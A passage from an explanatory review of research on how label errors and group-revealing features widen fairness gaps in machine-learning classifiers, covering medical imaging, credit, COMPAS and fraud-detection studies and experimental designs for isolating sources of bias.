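Across the datasets, the FT Transformer coped better with targeted errors than XGBoost, the most robust of the boosted-tree models. Its best version had a higher AUC on 10 of 13 datasets, and its AUC fell by a third less on average. But its performance depended more on its *hyperparameters*, the settings that developers choose before training. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.2% across settings, compared with 2.03% for XGBoost, and its average version lost more performance than XGBoost's. A team that has only flawed labels for choosing settings may not find the best version.

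Jackson and colleagues suggest that attention, which lets a transformer weigh features differently for each case, may reduce the influence of corrupted inputs, while boosted trees choose one split at a time and may settle on a split that reflects the label errors. The benchmark did not test either hypothesis. It is also unclear why flipped labels would count as corrupted inputs, since the experimenters changed the labels and left the features intact.

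Models designed for fairness gave weak protection, even though the experimenters specified which feature the errors depended on. The best of the three, FairEG, lost only 0.8% to 3.6% of its AUC, but its AUC on correct labels was already 24% below CatBoost's. The gap in true positive rates grew by 169% for FairGS with an equalized odds constraint. FairRS did worst. Its measure of equalized odds worsened by more than 300%, and its AUC fell by 4.6%. These models did not remove the effect of the errors, although large percentages can describe small changes if the original gap was small. Demographic parity constraints generally gave steadier results than equalized odds constraints, as one might expect, since demographic parity does not use labels.

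The protection was even weaker when errors depended on more than one attribute. In tests on the unemployment data, label flips that affected only people with a particular combination of race and migration status changed CatBoost's accuracy by just 0.12%, but some gaps for minority groups grew by up to 700%. Fairness-aware models helped only if their constraint covered the attribute that the errors depended on. In hospital readmission data, where the flip rate rose with age, the disparity for patients aged 30 to 40 was larger than their low flip rate would suggest. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to the inflated labels of older patients, which distorted false positive rates for younger patients.

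### Random errors and unequal base rates

Random label flips can widen gaps between groups even when they don't depend on group membership. On data about US colleges, flipping 30% of labels at random nearly doubled the SVM's disparity in equalized odds between institutions with many veterans and others, from 0.065 to 0.124. The same flips slightly widened the gap in false negative rates on the hypertension data and slightly narrowed the disparity on the hospital readmission data, so it is hard to predict whether random flips will widen or narrow a gap.

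Jackson and colleagues point to differences in base rates. Suppose half of one group and a tenth of another are truly positive, and every label has a 30% chance of being flipped. In the first group, 70% of the recorded positives are correct. In the second, 7 people in 100 are correctly recorded as positive and 27 wrongly, so only 21% of the recorded positives are correct. A model therefore has much less reliable evidence about what a positive case looks like in the second group.

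An ideal model with a threshold of one half would make the same decisions as before, so the wider gaps must come from limited data, limited models or both. This is consistent with the benchmark's finding that the models with the steadiest accuracy, such as Robust-GBDT and CatBoost, also tended to have the steadiest gaps. It is also consistent with the finding that some models tended to lose more accuracy on datasets with many features, which give a model more ways to fit label errors.

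### When most of a group's labels are wrong

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with photographs in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. In one task, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds after training on images in which most waterbirds appeared in front of water. The minority groups were waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. They measured accuracy in the group that the model classified least accurately.

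Group DRO, which is related to the method that failed on the unemployment data, scored 90.6% without added errors and 52.2% when 30% of all labels were flipped at random. Mislabelled examples look like hard ones because the model's predictions keep disagreeing with their labels, so a method that concentrates on high errors also concentrates on mislabelled examples.

KNN-RAD, which corrects each label using similar images, did better with random flips, scoring 68.9% at the same rate. But when the errors affected only the minority groups, its score fell from 88.1% at a flip rate of 10% to 7.5% at 60%. The formula predicts a collapse above one half, because most of the similar images then have the wrong label too. Jo and colleagues' method still scored 78.3%. It needs a small reference set with correct labels and known groups, and gives more weight to training images that resemble that set.

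## How group-revealing features channel label errors to one group

The threshold formula in the previous section assumed that a model can distinguish the groups. A model that can't must apply one rule to everyone, so errors in one group's labels change its decisions about both groups. How much the features reveal about group membership therefore determines who is harmed by label errors.

### A weighted average of two rules

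Among people with the features x, the share with a positive label is an average over the groups they might belong to:

P(positive label | x) = P(A | x) × P(positive label | x, A) + P(B | x) × P(positive label | x, B)

With enough data, a model learns the left-hand side. The weights P(A | x) and P(B | x) are the probabilities that someone with features x belongs to A or B. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) used this decomposition in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* to predict where label errors would do harm. If the features identify the group, one weight is 1 and the other is 0, so the model learns a separate rule for each group. If the features carry no information about the group, the weights are the groups' shares of the population, as Jones and Glocker note, and the model applies the same mixture of the two rules to everyone.

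Suppose group B makes up 30% of the people at every feature value, and the data record 25% of its positives as negative. A's labels are all correct, and people with the same features have the same true probability p of being positive in either group. The recorded probability is then p in A and 0.75p in B. If the bank adds a postcode that identifies B, the model learns both rules. Its effective threshold is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 for B and 0.5 for A. Without the postcode, it learns

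0.7 × p + 0.3 × 0.75p = 0.925p

and its effective threshold is 0.5/0.925, or about 0.54, for everyone.

When a postcode only partly reveals the group, the threshold is higher for people whose features make them more likely to be in B. It is 0.59 for someone with a 60% chance of being in B and 0.65 for someone with a 90% chance. The same thresholds apply to members of A, so the label errors harm people who resemble B, whichever group they belong to.

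Hiding the group also changes the total harm. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have chances of repaying spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the model can identify B, the label errors make it refuse 50 applicants who were more likely than not to repay, all from B. If it can't, it refuses about 40 such applicants, 28 of them from A. Those 40 had at most a 54% chance of repaying, so nearly half would have defaulted. The bank makes about eight more mistakes than it would with a model trained on correct labels if the model can identify B, and fewer than two more if it can't.

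B's gain comes partly at A's expense, and A's loss grows with B's size and flip rate. If B made up 80% of the population and half of its positives had the wrong label, a model that couldn't identify B would apply a threshold of 0.83 to everyone, including people in A, whose labels are correct.

### Harm without a gap

When both groups share the harm, their true positive rates can fall by similar amounts. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity all compare groups with each other, so a measure based on any of them may show no change while the model gets worse for both groups.

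In an extreme example, Ceccon and colleagues changed every "no reoffence" label among Black defendants in the COMPAS training data to "reoffence". Since "no reoffence" is the positive class here, the true positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model classified correctly. With the original labels, a support vector classifier had a gap of 0.18 in this rate between white and Black defendants. With the altered labels, both this gap and the difference in positive predictions were zero, but only because the model predicted that everyone would reoffend, which made its true positive rate zero in both groups.

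### Label errors in medical images

To test their prediction, Jones and colleagues used five collections of medical images with one to three sensitive attributes each, giving eleven dataset-attribute pairs. For each pair, they trained a network to predict the attribute from the image and used its AUC to measure group separability. They changed 25% of the positive labels in one group to negative, trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and compared their accuracy on a clean test set.

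The last column of the table follows from how common disease was in each group.

| Images | Group with flipped labels | AUC for predicting the attribute | Share of the group's labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (PAPILA) | Women | 0.64 | 5% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Women | 0.72 | 3% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Aged 60 or over | 0.80 | 7% |
| Retina (PAPILA) | Aged 60 or over | 0.81 | 8% |
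| Skin photographs (Fitzpatrick17k) | Darker skin | 0.89 | 3% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Aged 60 or over | 0.92 | 24% |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | Aged 60 or over | 0.93 | 19% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Non-white | 0.94 | 23% |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | Non-white | 0.95 | 16% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Women | 0.98 | 23% |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | Women | 0.99 | 17% |

Jones and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any combination with an AUC below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy fell in the group with the flipped labels, and the other group mostly kept its accuracy. The exception was MIMIC, where flipping women's labels also significantly reduced accuracy for men. Jones and colleagues think the model had learned a separate rule for each sex, which left it with fewer examples from which to learn the men's rule.

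The pattern fits the theory, but the combinations differed in more than separability. Every combination with separability above 0.9 uses chest X-rays. Those collections have 127,118 and 183,207 images, while the others have between 420 and 16,012, and small losses are easier to detect in large datasets. Disease was also much more common in the X-ray collections, so the same flip rate changed far more of the labels. In a group where only 12% of patients are ill, accuracy can't fall much even if the model misses many more of them. The datasets stayed in mostly the same order at other flip rates, but this doesn't rule out dataset size or disease prevalence as explanations.

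A second experiment gives better evidence for the mechanism. Jones and colleagues froze each disease classifier and retrained only its last layer to predict the sensitive attribute. Among networks trained on flipped labels, those whose images revealed more about the attribute also encoded more about it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant association. The images were the same in both cases, so the label errors must have caused the networks to learn the patient's group, which helps predict which sick patients are labeled healthy.

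### The same task with hidden and visible groups

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided most of the differences between datasets by using one collection of mammograms and one task, telling dense breast tissue from fatty tissue. They compared groups defined by the scanner's manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly (an AUC of 1.00), with random thirds of the data, which it couldn't tell apart (0.50). In one group at a time, they relabelled scans as fatty for 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories.

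They set each model's threshold so that it classified 10% of the negatives in a validation set as positive. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that had the same errors as the training data. The table gives true positive rates, measured against correct labels.

| Group with label errors | Share of scans | Its rate with no errors | Its rate, correct validation labels | Its rate, flawed validation labels | Other groups, correct validation labels | Other groups, flawed validation labels |
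|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random third | 33% | 92% | 91% | 83% | 91% | 83% |
| Fujifilm | 3% | 92% | 75% | 73% | 91% | 90–91% |
| GE | 8% | 91% | 78% | 73% | 91–94% | 90–93% |
| Hologic | 89% | 92% | 90% | 52% | 94% | 83–84% |

When the errors affected one of the smaller manufacturers, its true positive rate fell by 13 to 17 points even with correct validation labels, while the other groups' rates hardly fell. With correct validation labels, errors in a random third did almost no harm, because they lowered everyone's scores by about the same amount and a lower threshold could compensate. With flawed validation labels, the rate fell by about 9 points in all three random groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the problem.

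The Hologic results show that a group's share of the data and the validation labels matter as well as separability. Because Hologic supplied 89% of the scans, its scores mostly determined the threshold, and correct validation labels could undo nearly all the damage. With flawed validation labels, Hologic's true positive rate fell to 52%, because about a fifth of the recorded negatives were really dense scans with the wrong label. A threshold that lets only 10% of recorded negatives through must reject about half of those mislabeled scans. The model can't distinguish them from correctly labeled dense scans, so it rejects about half of the correctly labeled ones too.

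This is a cleaner test than comparing datasets, though scanner manufacturers are only a stand-in for demographic groups. Stanley and colleagues also had to assume that the original density labels were correct.

### Label flips in seven datasets

Ceccon and colleagues tested more kinds of data, including five tabular datasets. They flipped different shares of the disadvantaged group's positive labels in the training and validation data, and repeated each experiment ten times. They used logistic regression for the tabular data and neural networks for the images. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates.

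| Dataset and attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | Group removed, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
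| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Employment survey, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Flipping all the positive labels widened the gap by 0.27 to 0.47 where the AUC was above 0.9, and by less than 0.2 on the skin photographs and the German credit data. It had little effect on the two datasets with an AUC below 0.7. These results are less open to the objection about rare diseases, because a true positive rate is calculated only from people who are truly positive. Flip rates of 80% and 100% are unrealistic, but even at 20% the increase was statistically significant for the chest X-rays, the skin photographs and both attributes in Adult.

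The small change on COMPAS hides a large loss, as the true positive rates for each group show.

| Dataset and attribute | Advantaged group, no flips | Advantaged group, all flipped | Disadvantaged group, no flips | Disadvantaged group, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 46% | 52% | 44% | 3% |
| Adult, gender | 61% | 60% | 53% | 5% |
| COMPAS, race | 85% | 22% | 68% | 7% |
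| Employment survey, ethnicity | 83% | 75% | 79% | 66% |

On the X-rays and Adult, almost all the harm fell on women. On COMPAS, the rate for white defendants dropped by 63 points although none of their labels had changed. The employment survey reveals ethnicity about as poorly as COMPAS reveals race, yet the rates for both of its groups fell much less, probably because the disadvantaged group makes up only 11% of the survey but 40% of the COMPAS data. If the features revealed nothing about the group, flipping all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels would raise the effective threshold to 0.83 in COMPAS but only to 0.56 in the survey.

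Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased, meaning only that they added no flaws to them, so the original labels may already contain errors. They also flipped the group's positive labels at random, whereas real errors may be more common in certain kinds of cases.

### Leaving a group out

In one case, removing unmarried people from the Adult training data significantly narrowed the gap between married and unmarried people, from 0.36 to 0.29. Unmarried people in these data are much less likely to have high incomes. A model trained without them can't learn this difference, so it is probably less likely to require stronger evidence before predicting that an unmarried person has a high income.

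This matters for the earlier finding that leaving a group out can be better than including it with a fifth of its positives mislabelled. The one clear example was also marital status, where leaving unmarried people out narrowed the gap by 0.13. Leaving them out narrowed it by 0.07 even when the labels were correct, so about half of the benefit was unrelated to label errors.

Whether a group's share of the data matters may also depend on how separable the groups are. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on each dataset, then fine-tuned it on eleven mixtures of two groups, ranging from 0% to 100% of one group. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none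 from that source. The distance between the groups in the model's internal representation explained such differences better than a group's share of the original training data or the model's initial performance on that group, neither of which explained them consistently.

That distance differs from how well a network can predict the group from the image. Age is easy to predict from chest X-rays, with an AUC of 0.93 in MIMIC, but the share of older patients in that dataset made no difference. This is consistent with the last-layer experiment, in which networks showed signs of using group information when trained on flipped labels but little sign of it when trained on the original labels.

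### The cost of removing proxies

Ceccon and colleagues also varied the strength of the proxies within a dataset. They deleted the feature most correlated with the sensitive attribute, retrained the model, and repeated this until the remaining features predicted the attribute no better than chance. On Adult, with gender as the attribute, label flips widened the gap less as the proxies became weaker. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between datasets, because the people and their labels stayed the same. But a gap can also narrow because the advantaged group does worse.

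A proxy may also carry real information about the true label. In the earlier example with three strengths of evidence, groups A and B had 1,000 members each and base rates of 40% and 20%. The table shows how that example changes when some of B's positives are labelled negative.

| Share of B's positives mislabelled | Mistakes, group revealed | True positive rates in A and B, group revealed | Mistakes, group hidden | True positive rates in A and B, group hidden |
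|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 80%, 50% | 400 | 80%, 80% |
| 30% | 400 | 80%, 0% | 400 | 80%, 80% |
| 35% | 400 | 80%, 0% | 440 | 50%, 50% |

At a flip rate of 30%, hiding the group no longer adds mistakes, and it prevents the model from rejecting every positive case in B. At 35%, if the group is hidden, moderate evidence no longer meets the threshold for anyone. Hiding the group still closes the gap, but it adds 40 mistakes and lowers A's true positive rate by 30 percentage points.

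Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that dropping a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people alike in all other features, it correlates with the recorded label in one direction and with the true label in the other. The proof of this version assumes that predictions are linear in the feature. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but police patrol one person's neighbourhood more heavily. That person probably committed fewer offences, so they may be less likely to offend again, yet more likely to be arrested again. In that case, a model trained on arrests would use the neighbourhood to wrongly rank that person as the higher risk.

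If the neighbourhood itself strongly affects crime, both correlations may have the same sign, and keeping the feature may help. The same is true in the table, where B has a lower base rate and the label errors make it look even lower. Developers usually can't check whether the signs match, because that requires the true label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that an ideal model never gets worse by using more features if the label errors are random and unrelated to every feature.

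Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version of their data that included both spending and illness, which made it possible to test the idea on health costs. One model predicted future costs from 150 features. A second predicted them from only the 128 features that described current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it selected more Black patients for the programme, whatever the programme's size.

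Removing group information from an image is harder, because there is no column to delete. Developers can train the network to discard anything that identifies the group, an approach called *fair representation learning*. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that this approach can't be both effective and harmless when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. If group information doesn't help to predict the recorded label, an ideal network already ignores it. If it does help, removing it makes those predictions worse. The method can therefore improve predictions only if the bias is absent from the test data, for example when only the training labels contain errors.

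Even then, in experiments on the same eleven combinations of medical images and attributes, Jones and colleagues found that it did little about label errors, and where separability was low it made predictions worse for both groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* also found no advantage over ordinary training. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, it worked best when they had corrupted one group's images and the images clearly revealed the group.

 

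Deleting columns succeeds on tables, but fair representation learning may fail on images because the signs of group and disease overlap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that suppressing group information can lower performance without helping the affected group. The results for tables and images don't necessarily conflict, since Ceccon and colleagues measured the gap between groups, while Jones and colleagues measured each group's accuracy.

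## Experiments that isolate one source of bias

Real datasets often have flawed features and flawed labels at once, so a gap in error rates doesn't show which flaw caused it. To find out, researchers change one thing, keep everything else the same and see whether the gap changes. The table lists six ways to do this.

| Design | Held fixed | Varied | Measured | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
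| Bias injection | People, algorithm, test labels | Strength of one or more flaws in the training data | Each group's error rates | How much harm a flaw of that kind and strength does |
| Synthetic world | The true rule, which the researchers wrote | Flaw, sample size, training method | Agreement with the true rule | Whether a method finds the truth under stated assumptions |
| Relabelling | People and features | Original or corrected labels | Errors against the corrected labels | How much harm the real label errors do |
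| Feature swap | People and labels | Which features the model gets, or how well someone measured them | Each group's error rates | How much the gap depends on those features |
| Decomposition | Features and labels | Size of the training sample, type of model | The level at which each group's error stops falling | Whether more data or another model would close the gap |
| Model comparison | The flawed data | Algorithm | Each group's error rates | Whether the harm depends on the algorithm |

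### Why the test labels must be clean

In bias injection, researchers set aside a test set, add a known flaw to the remaining data, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the unaltered data. They repeat this with several random splits, because one run may show a gap by chance.

The test labels must be free of the flaw, because otherwise errors the model learned from it will be scored as correct. Suppose half of group B have an 80% chance of being positive and the other half have a 20% chance. The table shows how accurate the best model for B appears as more of B's positives are mislabeled.

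| Share of B's positives mislabelled | Accuracy against flawed labels | Accuracy against true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 71% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

At 30%, scoring the model against the flawed test labels makes it look damaged when it isn't. At 100%, a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect score on those labels. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar fall and rise in an earlier experiment by Wick and others on synthetic data.

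A bank that blocks an application as fraudulent never learns whether it was right, but it may still record the case as fraud and train its next model on it. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this practice in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, using over 500,000 real applications for bank accounts. At each of four steps, they trained a new model and chose a threshold at which it seemed to flag 5% of honest applicants. The false positive rate for older applicants, measured against the real labels, rose from 8% at the first step to 30% at the last, when the rate for younger applicants was 15%. The bank would not have noticed the increase, because earlier false alarms were labeled as fraud in its validation data.

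### Crossing two flaws

Injecting one flaw at a time can miss harm that occurs only when two flaws coincide. A factorial experiment trains a model on every combination. The earlier example with three strengths of evidence gives these gaps in true positive rates between A and B:

| | B's labels correct | 30% of B's positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Features hide the group | 0 points | 0 points |
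| Features reveal the group | 30 points | 80 points |

Revealing the group adds 30 points to the gap, and label errors add nothing when the group is hidden. Together they add 80, so 50 points come from the interaction between the two flaws. A researcher who tested label errors only with the group hidden would conclude that they don't widen the gap.

Ceccon and colleagues ran such a factorial experiment by flipping labels at several rates and deleting proxies one after another. They plotted the gap against the flip rate for each set of features, so each line's slope shows how strongly label errors affect the gap with those features. If the two flaws acted independently, the lines would be parallel.

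### Synthetic worlds

Researchers who inject flaws into real data must assume that the original labels are right, but with synthetic data they know the true labels because they wrote the rule that generates them. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes software for such experiments. The user generates or supplies data, injects flaws into the training half, chooses a model and a fairness method, and compares the results on flawed and clean data. In one example, a method that removes correlations with the sensitive attribute seemed to improve accuracy when tested on flawed data, but made little difference on clean data.

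In the main experiments, 20% of the simulated people belonged to the minority, and each person had three features drawn from bell curves. A fixed rule for each group turned the features into a correct decision, and the software then flipped 40% of the decisions at random to produce the ordinary labels. The researchers trained a logistic regression under an equalized odds constraint and measured its *fidelity*, the share of test cases in which it agreed with the correct decision, over 50 repetitions.

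The first experiment tested a theorem by Blum and Stangl. They proved that if the data omit some of the minority's positive cases, an equalized odds constraint can recover the correct rule, provided that base rates are equal and certain other conditions hold. The constraint worked in the simulation, but only with a lot of data. Average fidelity was 0.84 with 300 training examples, 0.94 with 3,000 and 0.98 with 30,000, although the model had only seven parameters. When the groups' base rates differed, the constraint failed even with 30,000 examples. With base rates of 80% in the majority and 50% in the minority, fidelity for the minority was 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

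The label-bias experiment kept the majority's flip rate at 40% and varied the minority's from 0% to 45%. Fidelity for the minority fell as the minority's flip rate moved away from 40%, even when the change made the labels more accurate, because the equalized odds constraint is calculated from recorded labels. If the minority's flip rate is 10%, the correct rule has a true positive rate of 90% against the minority's recorded labels and 60% against the majority's. The correct rule therefore violates the constraint, so the trained model cannot use it.

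The fall in fidelity shows what the constraint does when label quality differs between groups. Without the constraint, a flexible model with enough data would still learn the correct rule under the threshold formula, because all the flip rates were below one half and the features determine the correct decisions with certainty. To measure the effect of the label errors themselves, researchers also need to train an unconstrained model on the same data.

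Akpinar and colleagues simulated feature bias by setting the first feature to zero for some of the minority. Fidelity stayed above 0.95 at most levels of missing data, but fell to 0.635 when the feature was missing for the whole minority. The minority's rule weights the three features 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. A rule that ignores the first feature but weights the other two correctly would agree with the full rule in 63.4% of cases, so nearly all of the drop to 0.635 comes from missing information.

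The higher figure understates the harm the model would do in use. The test records were complete, but a hospital that fails to record a measurement for 70% of a group's past patients will probably fail to record it for future ones too. Even a model that had learned the minority's rule perfectly would then make the correct decision in only about 74% of the minority's cases (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 63.4%). A test of feature bias should therefore use correct labels but keep the feature flaw in the test records, because the model's inputs will have the same flaw in use.

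### The fair-world framework

Favier and colleagues use equations instead of simulated people. They assume that a biased process distorts a fair world into the recorded data, and the researcher has to specify both the fair world and the process. One possible assumption about the fair world is that the groups have equal base rates. Another, which they call "We're All Equal", is that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group. The process can be label bias or *selection bias*, in which some records never enter the data. Either kind of bias may depend on a person's group and true label but not on their other features.

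These assumptions restrict what the recorded data can look like. Favier and colleagues give this invented example:

| Degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

At every level, the women's rate is two thirds of the men's. If equally qualified men and women should truly have the same rate, flipping a third of the women's positive labels to negative would produce this table.

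Label bias can't explain the table if the fair world has equal base rates instead. No man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label and every man with a doctorate does, so the men's labels contain no flips and their true base rate is 45 out of 63, or 71%. Since 67% of women with doctorates have a positive label, at most a third of women's positive labels were flipped, and their true base rate is at most 41%. (Both calculations treat the percentages as exact, which such small numbers wouldn't justify in practice.)

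A check like this can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one. The table would look the same if women with each degree really were a third less likely to be positive, perhaps because they had studied different subjects.

Favier and colleagues also simulated fair data with equal base rates, introduced bias into the training data, and tested several fairness methods on the fair data. One method, adversarial debiasing, trains a model so that a second model can't infer the group from the first model's predictions. It did best under label bias but did poorly under selection bias, which is a good reason to specify the type of bias before judging a remedy.

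### Relabelling the same people

Relabelling measures the effect of errors that people made, rather than artificially injected ones. Researchers train the same algorithm on the same people and features with two sets of labels. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they replaced health costs with flare-ups of chronic illness as the label.

Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, created a dataset for this purpose from records of students' free time, study habits and exam grades. They asked people to predict the students' grades from limited information, expecting them to underrate boys, and a pilot study confirmed that they did. Each student therefore has two labels, an exam result and a biased human prediction. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, trains models on the human predictions and tests them against the exam results.

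Switching labels causes the change in the gap between the two models, but prejudice may not account for all of it. People who predict grades from a few facts will make mistakes about girls too, and errors can change the gap even when they are equally common in both groups. Lenders and Calders treat the exam result as fair because every student had the chance to show what they could do, unlike job applicants who are never hired. It is still an imperfect true label, because an exam can underrate some students, for instance if the teacher who marks it shares the stereotype.

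### Swapping features

A feature swap keeps the labels and changes the inputs. One way to do this is to measure a feature again, as Martins and colleagues did with paired models, one using oximeter readings and the other using arterial blood samples. Another is to add noise to the features, as Khani and Liang did.

Removing a feature is simpler, but the results are harder to interpret because the model may lose real evidence about the outcome along with a proxy for the group. Adding an artificial proxy avoids this ambiguity. In some experiments, Ceccon and colleagues added a column containing the sensitive attribute, coded as a number, plus random noise. Such a column can help predict the outcome only through its relation to the group. They adjusted the noise so that the column's correlation with the attribute was about 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With two equally large groups, the first three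 correlations correspond to AUCs of about 0.64, 0.79 and 0.95 for predicting the group from that column alone.

A feature's usefulness can also change between training and use. In a second experiment, Pombal and colleagues added two features that made fraud easier to detect in one group during training but were useless in the test data, as if fraudsters had adapted. The best models then performed worse and were less fair than models trained without the two features. They had relied on the new features and had not fully learned the older patterns, which still worked.

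### Learning curves and the noise term

Chen, Johansson and Sontag's decomposition doesn't require a second set of labels or features. It splits the gap between groups A and B into three differences:

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

N, B and V are each group's average noise, bias and variance. For a yes-or-no prediction, their definitions use the majority vote of many models, each trained with the same algorithm on a different random sample. For people with given features, noise is the chance that the best possible prediction differs from the recorded label. Bias is 1 if the majority vote differs from the best prediction, and 0 otherwise. Variance is the share of models that disagree with the majority vote.

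Suppose 70% of applicants with a certain profile have a positive label, and 80% of the models accept them. Accepting them is the best prediction, so noise is 0.3, bias is 0 and variance is 0.2. The average error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. This is less than 0.5, the sum of the three terms, because a model that doesn't make the best prediction is sometimes still right. The exact formula therefore multiplies noise by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which gives 0.18 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.38. When the majority vote differs from the best prediction, the formula subtracts variance, because the models that disagree with the majority are making the best prediction.

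Learning curves show how much of the gap in error rates between groups comes from variance. Researchers train models on random samples of increasing size n, measure each group's error on held-out data, and fit the curve αn^(−β) + δ to each group. Each curve flattens at δ, which combines bias and noise. If a more flexible model lowers δ, bias was contributing to it, because noise is the same for every model trained on the same features.

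Chen and colleagues applied this method to the Adult income data with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The gap in false negative rates between men and women shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The gap was about 0.06 with the full training data, and extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives 0.04. The gap in false positive rates was about 0.08, and collecting more similar data would not change it.

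To find out where better features might help, they looked for groups with unusually large gaps between women's and men's error rates. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the high-earning men. They suggest that the available features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

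But wrong labels could produce the same curves as weak features. Suppose one dataset has correct labels, but its features leave a 20% chance of error for everyone. In another, the features determine the true label, but a clerk has entered 20% of the labels wrongly at random. Both learning curves level off at 20% error, but in the second dataset the best model is right about everybody, and all its apparent errors are mistakes in the test labels. Chen and colleagues describe noise as the effect of unobserved variables, which is reasonable because they set label bias aside. If labels can be wrong, those unobserved variables include the clerk's mistakes.

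Wrong labels can make noise look smaller. If 60% of a group are truly positive and the features don't distinguish them from the rest, the noise is 40%. If half of those positives are labeled negative, only 30% of the group have a positive label and the measured noise falls to 30%. The group whose labels are worse can therefore look easier to predict. In the Adult dataset, one method estimated noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Women in these data rarely have high incomes, which makes "low income" a safe guess, but the decomposition doesn't show whether their records are right.

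Adding a feature may separate the two explanations. If the old features were weak, a useful new one lowers the level at which the curve flattens, but no feature can predict purely random mistakes in the labels. The test can mislead if the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a column identifying a careless clerk would improve predictions of the recorded label but might worsen predictions of the true label.

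### When the result depends on the model

The same flaw can do more harm in some algorithms than in others. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested six algorithms on bank account applications, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They gave each applicant an invented group label, A or B, assigned so as to create one flaw at a time. They made ten versions of the data for each flaw and tried 50 settings of each algorithm. The threshold allowed 5% of honest applicants overall to be flagged as fraudulent.

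| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Group sizes only | No gap on average, but large gaps in some versions |
| A's fraud rate two or four times B's | More false alarms and fewer missed frauds in A |
| Two added features that identify fraud better in B | More false alarms and more missed frauds in A |
| Honest people in A labelled as fraudsters until A's recorded fraud rate was twice B's | More false alarms in A |
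| A's real fraud rate twice B's, with enough of A's fraud labels removed to make the recorded rates equal | Error rates roughly balanced |

An identity helps explain the pattern. Here π is the group's fraud rate and precision is the share of flagged applicants who really are fraudsters:

false positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

If precision and the true positive rate stay the same, doubling the fraud rate from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the false positive rate. With the two added features, fraud rates were equal, so the gap had to come from lower precision in A. In the fourth row, fraud is so rare that relabelling only about 1% of A's honest applicants as fraudulent doubles its recorded fraud rate, and half of its recorded frauds are then false. In the last row, the label errors offset a real difference between the groups, so balanced error rates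 don't show that the labels are good.

Random forests were the fairest algorithm in the other experiments, but the least fair and most erratic when the added features predicted fraud better for group B. Deleting the group column balanced the error rates when only fraud rates differed, but widened the gap in false alarms when those features were added. A ranking of algorithms or remedies under one data flaw may therefore not hold under another.

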